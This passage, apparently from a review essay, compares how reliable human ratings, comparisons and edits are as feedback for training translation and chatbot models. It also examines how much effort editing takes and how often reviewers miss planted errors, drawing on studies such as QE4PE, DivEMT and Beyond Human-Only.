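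Later work has cited the filtered figures as the result. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, write that the usual belief in comparisons "turned out to be false for the task of machine translation", because agreement was 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons. These figures cover only the 8 and 5 most consistent raters, respectively. The paper also attributes the 0.39 to removing translations, when it came from removing raters. With all raters included and no standardising, agreement is 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) more accurately cites the 2018 study as evidence that comparisons don't improve agreement over ratings.

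Standardising the ratings is fair, and it raised agreement from 0.23 to 0.28. That was a statistically significant improvement over the raw ratings, but the standardised ratings were not significantly better than the comparisons. How much standardising helps presumably depends on how differently people use the scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where experts made aesthetic judgements, some annotators gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time and others 81% of the time. Comparisons produced more consistent rankings than ratings in that study. The correlation between an individual's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings.

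Kreutzer and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn from the feedback. They trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons. Because there were few human judgements, about four fifths of the training examples came from a separate set of 90,000 translations that a program had scored. On 1,314 new translations, the correlation between the reward model's scores and the number of errors was 0.22 for the model trained on ratings and 0.13 for the one trained on comparisons. Restricting the data to the most consistent raters barely changed these low correlations.

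Reinforcement learning with these reward models improved the translation system slightly. Its score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons. Training on reference translations would have raised the score by as much as 7 points.

The researchers see this as a sign that more reliable feedback makes better reward models. I doubt that reliability explains much of the difference, because the gap remained (0.26 for ratings and 0.13 for comparisons) when they used feedback from a program, which is consistent, instead of people. More likely, ratings work better because they record how good a translation is, not only which of two is better.

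### Correcting and marking translations

For the 2020 study, Kreutzer and colleagues recruited ten native German speakers, eight of whom were studying translation or interpreting. The participants worked on German machine translations of English talks. Each person corrected 100 sentences, marked the wrong words in another 100, and chose between correcting and marking for each of the last 100. To measure agreement, the researchers added 15 sentences from a separate short talk and repeated them after each part.

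Agreement here means agreement on the share of words to change or mark in each sentence. People agreed with each other far more when they corrected (0.54) than when they marked (0.20), and they were also more consistent with themselves (0.82 against 0.52). This surprised Kreutzer and colleagues, since marking looks simpler.

Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, or 42 seconds more on average, and needed 42 more clicks and keystrokes. When people could choose, they marked 62% of the sentences, though six of the ten said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting. The most common policy was to correct a sentence when words were missing or in the wrong order, and to mark it when a word was simply wrong, which saved looking up a better one. But this was hardly a shared rule, because people's choices on the repeated sentences agreed no better than chance (alpha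 −0.008).

The machine's translations also looked much worse when people corrected them than when people marked them. People left only 3 sentences (0.29%) untouched when correcting, compared with 273 (26.2%) when marking. They changed more than twice as many words as they marked, although the translations were about equally good in both parts.

Marks can't record a missing word or a wrong word order, which explains some of the difference. But editors changed practically every sentence, while markers saw nothing wrong with a quarter of them, and it is hard to believe that all those edits were needed. Over-editing is the natural explanation, and the researchers found examples of it, such as the laboured German phrase for "it was" mentioned earlier. They had removed sentences where the machine's output matched the reference translation exactly, so a few drafts that needed no correction were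 missing. Even so, being asked to correct a sentence seems to make people feel that they ought to change something.

These editors also overlooked real errors, in what Kreutzer and colleagues call the "telephone game" effect. One speaker said, "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today", meaning the ocean as it is now. The machine translation applied "today" to "look" instead of "ocean". The editor rewrote much of the sentence but kept this mistake, so the German now means "I study the chemistry of the oceans daily". In another talk, the machine translated the program name "cadnano" as "Caboano", and the editor left the wrong name in. Such errors are easy to miss because the German reads well and more obvious mistakes elsewhere in the sentence draw the editor's attention.

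### What the translation system learned

Kreutzer and colleagues then fine-tuned the translation system on about 1,000 corrected sentences and about 1,000 marked ones. The table gives two scores for the resulting systems, both measured against independent reference translations. Translation edit rate is the edit distance to the reference per 100 words, so lower is better. METEOR measures overlap with the reference, so higher is better.

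| Training data | Translation edit rate | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 42.7 |
| All corrections | 57.4 | 44.7 |
| A fifth of the corrections | 57.9 | 44.2 |
| All marks | 57.4 | 44.2 |
| Random marks | 58.1 | 43.5 |
| One number per sentence, from corrections | 57.4 | 44.7 |
| One number per sentence, from marks | 57.6 | 43.8 |

Marks were nearly as useful as corrections, even though people agreed on them much less. Corrections had a significant advantage only on METEOR. The system learned from marks despite the low agreement, perhaps because annotators' mistakes partly cancel out over a thousand sentences.

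As a check, a program marked half of the words at random. The system still improved a little, so some of the gain in the other rows must come simply from training on TED talks. The marks that people made helped significantly more than the random ones.

The most surprising result is in the last two rows, where the researchers gave every word in a sentence the same weight, based only on the share of words the person had changed or marked. For corrections, this made no difference to the scores. The system therefore gained nothing measurable from knowing how the editors had fixed each sentence, which is supposed to be the great advantage of edits. The test may have been too blunt to detect a gain, because the scores measure closeness to someone else's translation, and an over-edited sentence can be good German but be further from that translation.

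Three bilingual judges also compared 120 new translations from each fine-tuned system with those of the original system. They judged 49% of the translations better and about 35% worse after training on corrections, and 43% better and about 36% worse after training on marks. By this test, neither kind of feedback improved the system much.

Marks made better use of annotators' time than corrections did. Collecting all the marks took roughly as long as collecting a fifth of the corrections, but the marks reduced the edit rate to 57.4, while that fifth of the corrections reduced it only to 57.9. When Kreutzer and colleagues plotted quality against annotation time, marks were more efficient from about five and a half hours of total work onwards. They exaggerate, though, when they conclude that marks take "several orders of magnitude" less effort. By their own measurements, marking took a fifth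 of the time and a twentieth of the clicks and keystrokes per character.

### Are edits twice as reliable as comparisons?

The 0.54 for edits and the 0.24 for comparisons are hard to compare because they come from different people, who judged different sentences in different languages. Most of the editors were training to be translators and worked in their native German. The students who compared translations were fluent in German and English but had no translation training that we know of, and they judged English sentences. However, the 2018 pairs differed a lot in quality, which should have raised agreement on comparisons by making them easier than usual, but agreement was still low.

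The 2020 figures also have problems. They rest on only 15 sentences. Everyone corrected first and marked second, so people may have been more tired or less careful when they marked. They were also told that some sentences would be repeated and asked to be consistent. People could have retyped corrections they remembered, which would raise the 0.82 for self-agreement without making their judgement any better. People in the 2018 study were not asked to be consistent.

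Alpha can be misleading when the tasks differ. It measures disagreement within items relative to the spread across all items, so the same amount of disagreement gives a higher alpha when the items vary more. Suppose two people correct three sentences. The first changes 10%, 40% and 70% of the words, and the second changes 20%, 30% and 80%. They differ by 10 percentage points on every sentence, and alpha is 0.94. Suppose they then mark three sentences. The first marks 5%, 10% and 15% of the words, and the second marks 15%, 0% and 25%. They again differ by 10 points on every sentence, but alpha is only 0.35. People in the 2020 study changed more than twice as many words as they marked, so the shares of words changed probably also varied more, which could explain some of the gap between 0.54 and 0.20.

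The biggest problem is that the 0.54 concerns only how much people changed, which they seem to agree on more easily than other editing decisions. In *Improving CAT Tools in the Translation Workflow* (2019), three translators worked on the same 100 sentences with software that offered machine translations and passages from earlier work. They agreed on the number of edits a sentence needed, but not on which suggestion to start from or how long to spend.

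In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had professional translators correct machine translations of social media posts and biomedical abstracts into Italian and Dutch. A companion paper, *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), compares six of these translators for each language, all of whom had edited the same drafts. The share of the text each translator changed ranged from 6% to 22% for Italian and from 7% to 34% for Dutch. So even professionals differ by a factor of four or five in how much they think needs fixing.

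The editors also changed different words. The researchers measured the overlap between each pair of editors with the F1 score, which is 1 when both change exactly the same words. The average was 0.41, compared with 0.27 for a random baseline.

One English sentence asks why people "jump through extra hoops" to install Google Maps. The Italian draft had them making "one more jump", which is not an Italian idiom. One translator changed "jump" to "step" and left the rest alone. Another used the equivalent Italian idiom, which involves somersaults. A third wrote that people take "further and superfluous steps", and a fourth asked why iPhone users go to so much trouble, although the English sentence doesn't mention iPhones. All four saw that the phrase was wrong, but each fixed it differently. We could count this as agreement if we want to find the error, or as disagreement if we want to learn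 the right answer.

Edited texts are similar partly because the editors start from the same draft and, on average, leave most of it alone. Two people translating the same sentence from scratch might produce much less similar texts, even if their judgements differed no more than the editors' did.

A proper comparison of two kinds of feedback should have the same people give both on the same items, and should use each to answer the same question. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) did this for marks and comparisons. Professional translators working for Google judged news translations in three ways. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or chose the better of two without marking errors. The same three people judged each translation in all three ways.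 The researchers turned the marks into scores, with more points for serious errors, so that they could see which translation came out better under each method.

| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marks, one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Marks, side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Comparison only | 0.24 | 0.24 |

These alphas are all low, and all but one are nearly the same. Song and colleagues emphasise the advantage of showing translations side by side, but they concede that it did not significantly increase agreement between experts. They also collected the one-at-a-time marks a year before the rest, and they left out the Chinese segments judged by one unusually strict translator. Their pairs were close in quality, unlike those in the 2018 study, so it is a little odd that the alpha for comparisons was 0.24 in both.

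Seeing two translations together had a much clearer effect on how consistently individual translators marked errors. When both translations contained the same error, a translator who saw them separately marked it the same way in only 27% of cases for Chinese and 45% for German. Translators who saw them side by side did so in 68% and 79% of cases. Much of this increase may be copying, since an error is easy to mark again after marking it once. But consistency also rose between translations that nobody had seen together, to 47% and 64%, so the translators may have become more attentive in general.

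None of these studies had the same people edit and compare the same outputs, so we can't tell from the 0.54 and the 0.24 which form of feedback is more reliable.

### Agreement on comparisons of chatbot responses

Most of the comparisons that AI developers collect today are of chatbot responses. It is often less clear what makes a good response than what makes a good translation, which people can check against a source text. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) nevertheless report high agreement, 0.89, in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset in which three to five people compared each of more than 40,000 pairs of responses. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as alpha does, but in a version that hardly penalises small differences in the strength of a preference.

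However, they calculated this figure after cleaning the data. For each pair they kept only the three judgements that agreed most with each other, and they dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. The scale runs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). If five people answered −2, −1, 2, 2 and 3, they would keep 2, 2 and 3 and record close agreement, although two of the five had preferred the other response. Wang and colleagues list this filtering among the reasons for the high figure. The filtering may well make the data better for training, but the figure measures the consistency of the cleaned labels, which is higher than that of people's original judgements.

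Several datasets from 2026 give a better idea of how often people agree before such cleaning. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues had experts compare long AI-written research reports. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) covers responses to people with dementia, and *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) covers conversations where a system helps a user with a practical task. *AttuneBench* (2026) and *SocialArena* (2026) test emotional and social intelligence.

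| Dataset | How often two people agree | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | 71% | 0.43 |
| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (without ties) | 65% | 0.30 |
| *AttuneBench* | 58% | −0.02 to 0.23 |
| *SocialArena* | 57% | not given |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | not given | 0.52 to 0.59 |

The 57% figure for *SocialArena* comes from its published results. Three annotators each chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39% of the items, exactly two agreed on 53%, and all differed on 8%. Two of the three annotators picked at random would therefore agree on 39% plus a third of 53%, or about 57%. The paper calls the annotators' consistency high because three people guessing at random would all agree only 6% of the time, but random guessing is a very weak baseline.

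The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks differed in difficulty and number of options. Lv and colleagues deliberately made theirs hard by removing reports with obvious faults and keeping only the two best for each question, since an easy choice would have taught their model little. Even so, their experts agreed more often than the annotators in most of the other datasets.

Annotators can disagree without anyone being careless. In *AttuneBench*, the two annotators who agreed least, on 49% of the comparisons, also differed most in background: one was a woman aged 18 to 24 with anxiety, and the other a man aged 25 to 34 with no diagnosis. They may have wanted different things from an emotionally intelligent chatbot. With three annotators this is only suggestive, but it shows why perfect agreement would be a strange goal for such a task. Judges who are too much alike can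 also easily reach high agreement. In *TaP* (2025), language models that compared responses agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, far more often than people did, but they could all have had the same biases.

People sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments, even of responses written for them, and differences in taste between people can't explain this. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot responses to questions they had really asked, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases. This rose to 74% where they had first called one response "much better" and fell to 59% where they had called it "slightly better". Some of the other cases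 were not reversals, since people could also answer that the two responses were about the same. The researchers dropped the slight preferences when they trained and tested their reward model.

Comparisons are easy to combine, a practical advantage not reflected in these figures. Suppose that one report in each of Lv's pairs is better, that every expert is equally likely to pick it, and that their mistakes are independent. An agreement of 71% then means that each expert is right about 83% of the time, and a majority of three is right about 92% of the time. These assumptions are generous, because some pairs are harder than others and experts can share a prejudice, for instance in favour of longer reports. But voting removes a good deal of random error, as averaging does for ratings.

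Disagreements between edits can't be averaged out. A developer with six edited versions of one sentence has to choose the best one, which is itself a comparison, or ask someone to merge them.

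## How much work editing takes

In the Heidelberg study, people took about five times as long to correct a sentence as to mark it. Typing takes only part of that time, because an editor also has to read the draft, check it against the source and decide what to change. Edit distance doesn't measure any of this other work. Translation researchers have studied it for decades, because translation companies want to know whether correcting a machine's draft is faster than translating from scratch.

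### Time, typing and thinking

Hans-Peter Krings, a German researcher who filmed people correcting machine translations around 1990, developed the usual way to describe the work. He divided it into three kinds of effort, which *How to deal with errors in machine translation* (O'Brien, 2022) explains. Temporal effort is the time the job takes. Technical effort is the physical work of deleting, inserting and moving text. Cognitive effort is the thinking needed to understand the source, compare the draft with it and choose a repair.

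Researchers measure temporal effort by timing the editor, and they now use editing time outside translation too. *Time Is Effort* (2025), for example, uses it to evaluate grammar-correction tools. To measure technical effort, researchers log keystrokes and mouse clicks or calculate the edit distance. These methods can give different results. If an editor rewrites a phrase and then restores the original, the log shows many keystrokes, but the edit distance is zero.

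Thinking is much harder to measure. Nunes Vieira (2017) notes in *Cognitive effort and different task foci in post-editing of machine translation* that researchers can only estimate it indirectly. They can ask editors to think aloud, which slows the work, or to watch a recording afterwards and explain what they were doing, which relies on memory. Eye trackers record how long the gaze rests on a word and how far the pupils widen, but pupils also react to light. Other studies count pauses in typing or ask editors to rate their own mental effort.

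The three kinds of effort can easily diverge. Suppose one reviewer spends two minutes looking up the right dose of a medicine and then changes a single digit, while another restyles twenty headings without reading the text below them. The second reviewer has a much larger edit distance but has checked far less. Daems (2016), in *A translation robot for each translator?*, found that the edit rate (HTER) correlated poorly with measures taken while people worked, and that different errors in the draft increased different kinds of effort.

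Editors also don't necessarily put their mental effort where an overseer would want it. Nunes Vieira had 19 people edit news articles in front of an eye tracker, and nine others think aloud while editing the same articles. Effort was higher where editors were thinking about vocabulary and grammar, but it showed no such link with thoughts about the text's structure or real-world use. The samples are small, but the results suggest that an editor can work hard on the wording without thinking much about how the text will affect its reader.

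### Editing against translating from scratch

Early results were mixed. *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (Green, Heer and Manning, 2013) reports Krings's finding that on paper, editing took 7% less time than translating, but on a computer screen it took 20% more. The paper also describes company trials in which editing saved time but had different effects on quality. Autodesk's reviewers found fewer errors in edited texts, while edited texts had more errors in a trial at the Latvian firm Tilde.

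The table compares their own experiment with one by Daems and one reported in *How does the post-editing of neural machine translation compare with from-scratch translation?* (Jia, Carl and Wang, 2019). All three used English source texts and drafts from Google Translate.

| Study | Translators | Texts | Time saved by editing | Quality of edited texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and colleagues | 48 freelancers, 16 each for Arabic, French and German | 27 Wikipedia sentences | Significant in all three languages | Ranked higher |
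| Daems | 10 students and 13 professionals (Dutch) | 8 newspaper passages | Almost a second per word | No significant difference |
| Jia and colleagues | 30 students (Chinese) | A medicine leaflet, a dishwasher manual and two drinks brochures | Over 3 seconds per word on the leaflet and manual, not significant on the brochures | Similar scores, but less often chosen as best |

Individual results in the first study varied widely around the averages. Six of the 16 German translators were faster, on average, without a draft. When editing a draft, people typed less and paused less often, but their pauses were longer and took up more of the total time, as reading and thinking replaced some of the writing.

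In Daems's experiment, editors' eyes rested on each point for about 5 milliseconds less than translators' did. She concludes from this that editing takes less mental effort, but the difference, though statistically significant, is tiny. Most participants still preferred to translate from scratch.

The students in China saved time on the leaflet and the manual, probably because the drafts already contained technical terms they would otherwise have had to look up. On the brochures, editing did not significantly reduce the total time, but the students paused for 1.3 seconds less per word. The shorter pauses suggest that editing can be easier even when it isn't clearly faster. The students liked having a draft, and six of them secretly machine-translated whole texts they were supposed to translate from scratch. The researchers had to exclude that work.

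We should be careful with the claim that quality was equal. Jia and colleagues had four experts score translations of two of the texts by six students, and the experts' agreement was barely above chance (kappa of 0.03 for fluency and 0.07 for accuracy). Scores that noisy could easily hide a real difference. The experts also picked the best of seven versions of each sentence: three edited, three written from scratch and the raw draft. They chose a from-scratch version 60% of the time and an edited one 34% of the time. Even when several versions had the same scores, they usually preferred one written from scratch.

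The researchers suspect that style made the difference, since the guidelines had told editors that style mattered less. If so, direct comparison captured something that the rating scales didn't measure. The result also suggests that editing has a drawback that time savings don't show, although work by six students is thin evidence.

### How much a better draft helps

In a 2016 experiment with nine deliberately weakened translation systems, better drafts took less time to edit, with each extra point on the BLEU scale saving 0.16 seconds per word. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) tested whether this still held for the better neural systems that companies had begun to use.

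Fifteen professionals edited Czech translations of 99 passages from news, legal, audit and technical documents. The drafts came from 13 systems, though some passages had a human translation instead, or none. Another 17 professionals then reviewed the results. The table shows some figures from the first round. Similarity measures the overlap between the draft and the edited text, with 1 meaning no change.

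| Draft | BLEU | Similarity after editing | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | not applicable | 0.90 | 3.2 |
| M08 | 36.4 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| Google | 37.6 | 0.80 | 4.5 |
| M01 (lowest BLEU) | 25.4 | 0.65 | 5.1 |
| None | not applicable | not applicable | 6.0 |
| M11 | 37.4 | 0.80 | 8.0 |

Better systems led to fewer changes but did not reliably make editing faster. Editors changed M11's drafts as little as Google's but took almost twice as long, and longer than people who translated without a draft. For six of the 13 systems, editing was no faster than translating from scratch. Higher BLEU scores were associated with slightly slower editing across all 13 systems, but with faster editing among the best eight.

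Part of this is probably noise. Only one person edited each system's version of each document, so a few slow translators could have caused M11's poor result. Time is also hard to measure when people work at their own desks. The software once recorded 1,482 seconds for a single word, presumably because the translator was doing something else, so the researchers capped thinking time at ten seconds per word. They warn that such choices affect the results.

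Larger differences in draft quality are easier to see. In *DivEMT*, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) had 18 professionals translate the same English texts into six languages, three per language. Each person translated some texts from scratch and edited drafts of others, either from Google Translate or a weaker open system, mBART-50. The table shows the typical (median) speed-up from editing.

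| Language | Words per minute from scratch | Speed-up with Google | Speed-up with mBART-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 13.1 | 84% | 10% |
| Dutch | 13.6 | 119% | 61% |
| Italian | 8.8 | 96% | 95% |
| Turkish | 17.9 | 34% | 12% |
| Ukrainian | 8.0 | 71% | 14% |
| Vietnamese | 10.2 | 32% | 23% |

The better drafts saved more time in every language, though for Italian the difference was negligible. But the amount of editing didn't reliably predict the time saved. Editors changed Google's Ukrainian drafts more than those in any other language and still gained 71%, while the Turkish drafts needed little editing and the gain was only 34%. The Turkish translators were already the fastest without a draft, so they had less to gain. With three people per language, we can't separate the effect of the language from that of the individuals. Individual differences matter a great deal in such data. In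 QE4PE, Sarti and colleagues' statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing times when it included the translator and the passage, but only 41% without them.

People also misjudge their own speed. Four of the 18 translators in DivEMT felt that editing was slower than translating from scratch, although the recorded times showed that editing was faster for everyone. Sarti and colleagues suspect that a few terrible drafts were especially memorable.

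The speed measurements from these experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the drafts date from 2012 to 2021. Language models may reduce the work further. In a 2026 trial, four professionals corrected Arabic versions of English tourism texts, and most put less effort into a language model's drafts than into those of a conventional translation system. The effect of a language model's help during editing is less certain. When 26 students could use GPT-4's reasoning and suggestions while correcting translations, their working time did not change significantly.

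### What a short edit can mean

Good drafts need few corrections, which is convenient for someone overseeing a model. But an edit can also be short because the check was shallow, as with the hasty edit of the pharmacy instructions. In DivEMT, translators left about a quarter of Google's Dutch and Italian sentences untouched. DivEMT calls these sentences "errorless" but does not assess the quality of the final translations, so some may have contained errors that the translators missed.

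Edit distance can miss differences in quality because it does not measure how serious a mistake is. In the Czech experiment, reviewers received M11's raw output along with texts that other professionals had already edited once. They changed the raw output very little, with a similarity of 0.92, compared with an average of 0.93 for the edited texts. But they also graded the errors they found from 0 to 3, and the total per sentence averaged 0.83 for the raw output, against about 0.51 for texts in general.

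After a first round of editing, M11's translations had the lowest error score of all, 0.28. The first editors had worked slowly on these drafts and may have spent the extra time checking, or they may just have been better editors. A developer who looked only at the number of changes would see nothing unusual about their work.

How much editors change also depends on their instructions. The first editors changed M11's drafts much more than the reviewers did (a similarity of 0.80 against 0.92), probably in part because the reviewers had instructions to correct only true errors and not to apply their own preferences. O'Brien describes industry guidelines that distinguish light editing, which leaves clumsy style alone, from full editing, which aims for the quality of a human translation. She notes that the boundary is vague because people disagree about which fixes are essential.

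The amount of editing also depends on the editor's background. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), a study of specialised texts, translators had an average edit rate of 8%, while the rate for language technology experts was more than ten percentage points higher. The researchers suggest that the translators knew the convention of keeping as much of the draft as possible. Their lower rate may therefore not mean that they saw better drafts or missed more errors.

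Recording the editing time as well as the changes helps, because nobody can check a long text in ten seconds. But a long time doesn't prove that the editor was careful, as the one-word edit that took 1,482 seconds shows. Someone has to check a lightly edited response itself to find out whether it is good.

Checking takes a lot of time even when there is little to correct. The Czech reviewers spent an average of 3.4 seconds per word on texts that another professional had already edited, more than half the 6 seconds per word that translating from scratch took. Reviewers still have to read the text even when a better draft leaves them almost nothing to type.

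Careful comparisons take time too. At the reviewers' pace, checking two 200-word responses would take about 23 minutes, while the Czech professionals took about 19 to edit one machine draft of that length. These figures are only roughly comparable, because translators also have to read a source text, and an annotator can stop as soon as one response turns out to be dangerously wrong. But comparisons are usually much quicker than this, and part of the saving must come from reading less carefully. Someone who picks the better of two long medical answers after a minute has probably judged how well they were written without looking up the doses.

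## Errors that people overlook when editing and when comparing

To measure how many errors a reviewer misses, researchers need to know how many the text contained. They can make sure of this by planting errors before the review. They can also ask experts to look for errors before and after the review, although experts miss errors too. Most of these studies look at people editing translations, and a few look at people comparing or rating a chatbot's answers.

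### Planted errors in machine translations

For the QE4PE study, Sarti and colleagues planted 13 critical errors in machine translations that 24 professional translators then corrected, half working into Italian and half into Dutch. The errors included changed numbers and acronyms, a missing negation and a verb with its meaning reversed. The translators had the English source beside the draft.

Six of the translators, three for each language, saw only the text. The other 18 also saw one of three kinds of highlights on words that might be wrong. "Oracle" highlights covered words that at least two of three other professionals had changed in an earlier round. "Supervised" highlights came from a model trained on errors that people had marked. "Unsupervised" highlights showed where the translation system had been uncertain. The table gives the share of planted errors that the translators corrected,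 with six translators per column.

| Planted error | No highlights | Oracle | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 67% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Two numbers swapped | 17% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Negation removed | 50% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Verb reversed in meaning | 67% | 83% | 83% | 67% |
| Text added | 100% | 100% | 50% | 83% |
| Four wrong acronyms (average) | 4% | 46% | 29% | 38% |
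| All 13 errors | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |

Without highlights, these professionals corrected 44% of the errors. With highlights, they corrected between 60% and 63%, so they still missed about 40%. The paper reports the benefit of highlights as 16–20%, which must mean percentage points, since the relative increase is about 40%.

Roughly half to two thirds of that gain comes from the four acronyms. Three of them were in the same document, and nobody working without highlights corrected any of the three. A wrong acronym looks much like the right one, so an editor has to check it letter by letter against the source. For the other nine errors, the correction rate was 61% without highlights and 70–74% with them. A single translator changes the rate for one error by 17 points, so the rows for individual errors are illustrative at best.

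With highlights, the Italian translators edited more (12–16% of the text, versus 5% without them), while the Dutch translators edited less (9–11%, versus 14%). Sarti and colleagues suspect a cultural difference. But each condition had only three translators per language, and we have already seen that professionals differ widely in how much they edit, so personal habits could explain much of the result.

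The thirteen errors the researchers chose may not be typical, so other translators marked every error they could find in 148 segments (mostly single sentences), in both the drafts and the edited versions. They found 55 major errors in the Italian drafts and 19 in the versions edited without highlights. For Dutch, the number fell only from 39 to 24. These are net figures, since editors also introduce errors, but they suggest that the low rate for planted errors was not just due to chance.

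### Which errors survive editing

In *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, Yamada (2019) asked 28 Japanese students of English to correct a translation of a 486-word passage about Steve Jobs by Google's neural system. They corrected an average of 6.8 of its ten major errors. In an earlier experiment, 43 similar students corrected an average of 24.1 of the 31 major errors in a translation of the same passage by Google's older system.

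The students' correction rate was 68% for the better draft and 77.7% for the worse one, though in the conclusion, Yamada describes this difference as not significant. The better draft still led to a better translation, with 3.2 major errors left instead of 6.9, but the students were no better at catching the errors it contained. Haste is probably not the main reason they missed errors, since they had a week for the assignment, though it also included two other translations.

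Two sentences account for about half of the errors that the students left in. In one, Gil Amelio of Apple "turned to" the company NeXT, but in the Japanese draft he moved there. The draft sounds natural, and the students changed this sentence less than average, so most of them apparently saw nothing wrong. In the other, Jobs is credited as an executive producer of *Toy Story*, but in the draft he "became a member". The students changed this sentence more than average, so they had noticed a problem, but they could not fix it. Some wrote that he had invested money.

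A student who can't produce the right translation of "credited" when editing might still recognise it in a comparison, provided that one of the two responses contains it. A comparison would help much less with "turned to", because a student who is happy with the wrong version has no strong reason to reject it.

*The impact of machine translation* (Zhang and Qian, 2023) compared editing with translating from scratch. Ten second-year translation students in China did both, with texts of about 300 words. Three experienced teachers gave the edited translations 70.8 points on average and the from-scratch ones 76.7. The edited texts also had more accuracy errors, 17.9 against 14.4. However, all the students edited the same text and translated the other from scratch. Zhang and Qian took care to make the two texts equally difficult, but any remaining difference in difficulty could have affected the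 result.

Editing also made the students' errors more alike. When they translated from scratch, they got the phrase "native English speaker" wrong in several different ways. When they edited, seven of the ten kept the same mistranslation of "English speakers with no other language", which the machine had reduced to "English users". Asking several people and taking a vote works well when their mistakes are independent, but seven editors who all accept the same wrong phrase would outvote the three who don't. Eight of the ten students nevertheless said they felt more confident when editing.

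In *Beyond Human-Only* (Liu, Riley and colleagues, 2024), professionals edited three German translations of the same 460 English passages, one each from a middling translation system, GPT-4 (the top system in a 2023 competition), and human translators. For comparison, a language model also edited each translation, using automatic feedback about where the errors were. Experts then counted the errors.

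| Version | Major errors before editing | Change after human editing | Change after editing by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling system | 470 | −41% | −37% |
| GPT-4 | 211 | −4% | +9% |
| Human translators | 263 | −3% | −28% |

A 4% reduction from 211 errors is about nine fewer errors. The editors changed 68% of the passages in GPT-4's version, and the share of passages with no errors at all rose from 33.5% to 45.7%, so most of what they fixed must have been minor. A developer who saw edits in two thirds of the passages could wrongly conclude that the editors had checked everything carefully.

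The editors changed only 35% of the passages by human translators, although these contained more major errors than GPT-4's. Liu and colleagues suggest that people overlook errors in human translations because the patterns are familiar, while machine text looks odd enough that they check it more closely. Yamada similarly suggests that the students had difficulty because the neural system's errors resembled the ones students make themselves. If this is right, reviewers will miss more errors as models learn to write more like people.

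Having a second person edit the text did not reliably improve it. On a scale where lower is better, the human translations into German scored 3.79 before editing, 3.53 after one editor and 3.70 after two. Translations from Chinese into English improved with each round, from 2.05 to 1.91 and then 1.82. These scores are averages, and some passages in both language pairs got worse.

Knowledge of the subject seems to help more. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, in which translators changed less of the text than language technology experts did, also checked what happened to each machine error in 24 abstracts about language technology.

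| What happened to the machine's errors | Translators | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 194 | 255 |
| Changed, but still wrong | 33 | 30 |
| Left alone | 131 | 68 |

The translators left 37% of the errors uncorrected, and the experts left 19%. The convention of keeping as much of the draft as possible may still explain why the translators left some errors alone, but they also missed more. But the experts made more unnecessary edits. They replaced correct text with a different correct version 99 times, twice as often as the translators. They also introduced 33 new errors, while the translators introduced 26.

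The comparison is not quite fair to the translators. There were only four, including people who taught or studied translation, and the experts were encouraged to edit translations of their own papers. An author knows what the text is supposed to say, but few reviewers of AI outputs do.

### Drafts and suggestions in radiology

Outside translation, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) found a more encouraging result. Radiologists wrote reports from either a normal template or a simulated AI draft, and some drafts contained deliberate errors. The drafts seemed to save time, and accuracy remained about the same. But this was a pilot with 30 reports from drafts and 29 from the template, too few to rule out a modest increase in serious errors. The radiologists could also check the drafts against the scans.

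That is not always enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard diagnostic categories. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
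|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists chose the right category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Their task resembles the part of editing that edit distance doesn't record, deciding whether to accept what is already there. But choosing a category is not editing, and an AI product that was wrong as often as these suggestions were would probably lose its users' trust eventually.

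### Planted errors in comparisons

Unlike editors, people who compare two responses don't have to fix errors, but they do have to notice them and care about them more than about the other differences. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) tested this with answers to 40 general questions. GPT-4 wrote twelve kinds of answer to each question, some correct and some with deliberate mistakes, and the researchers edited answers by hand where the mistakes had not come out as intended. In one answer about coping with stress, the major errors included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day and to practise "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

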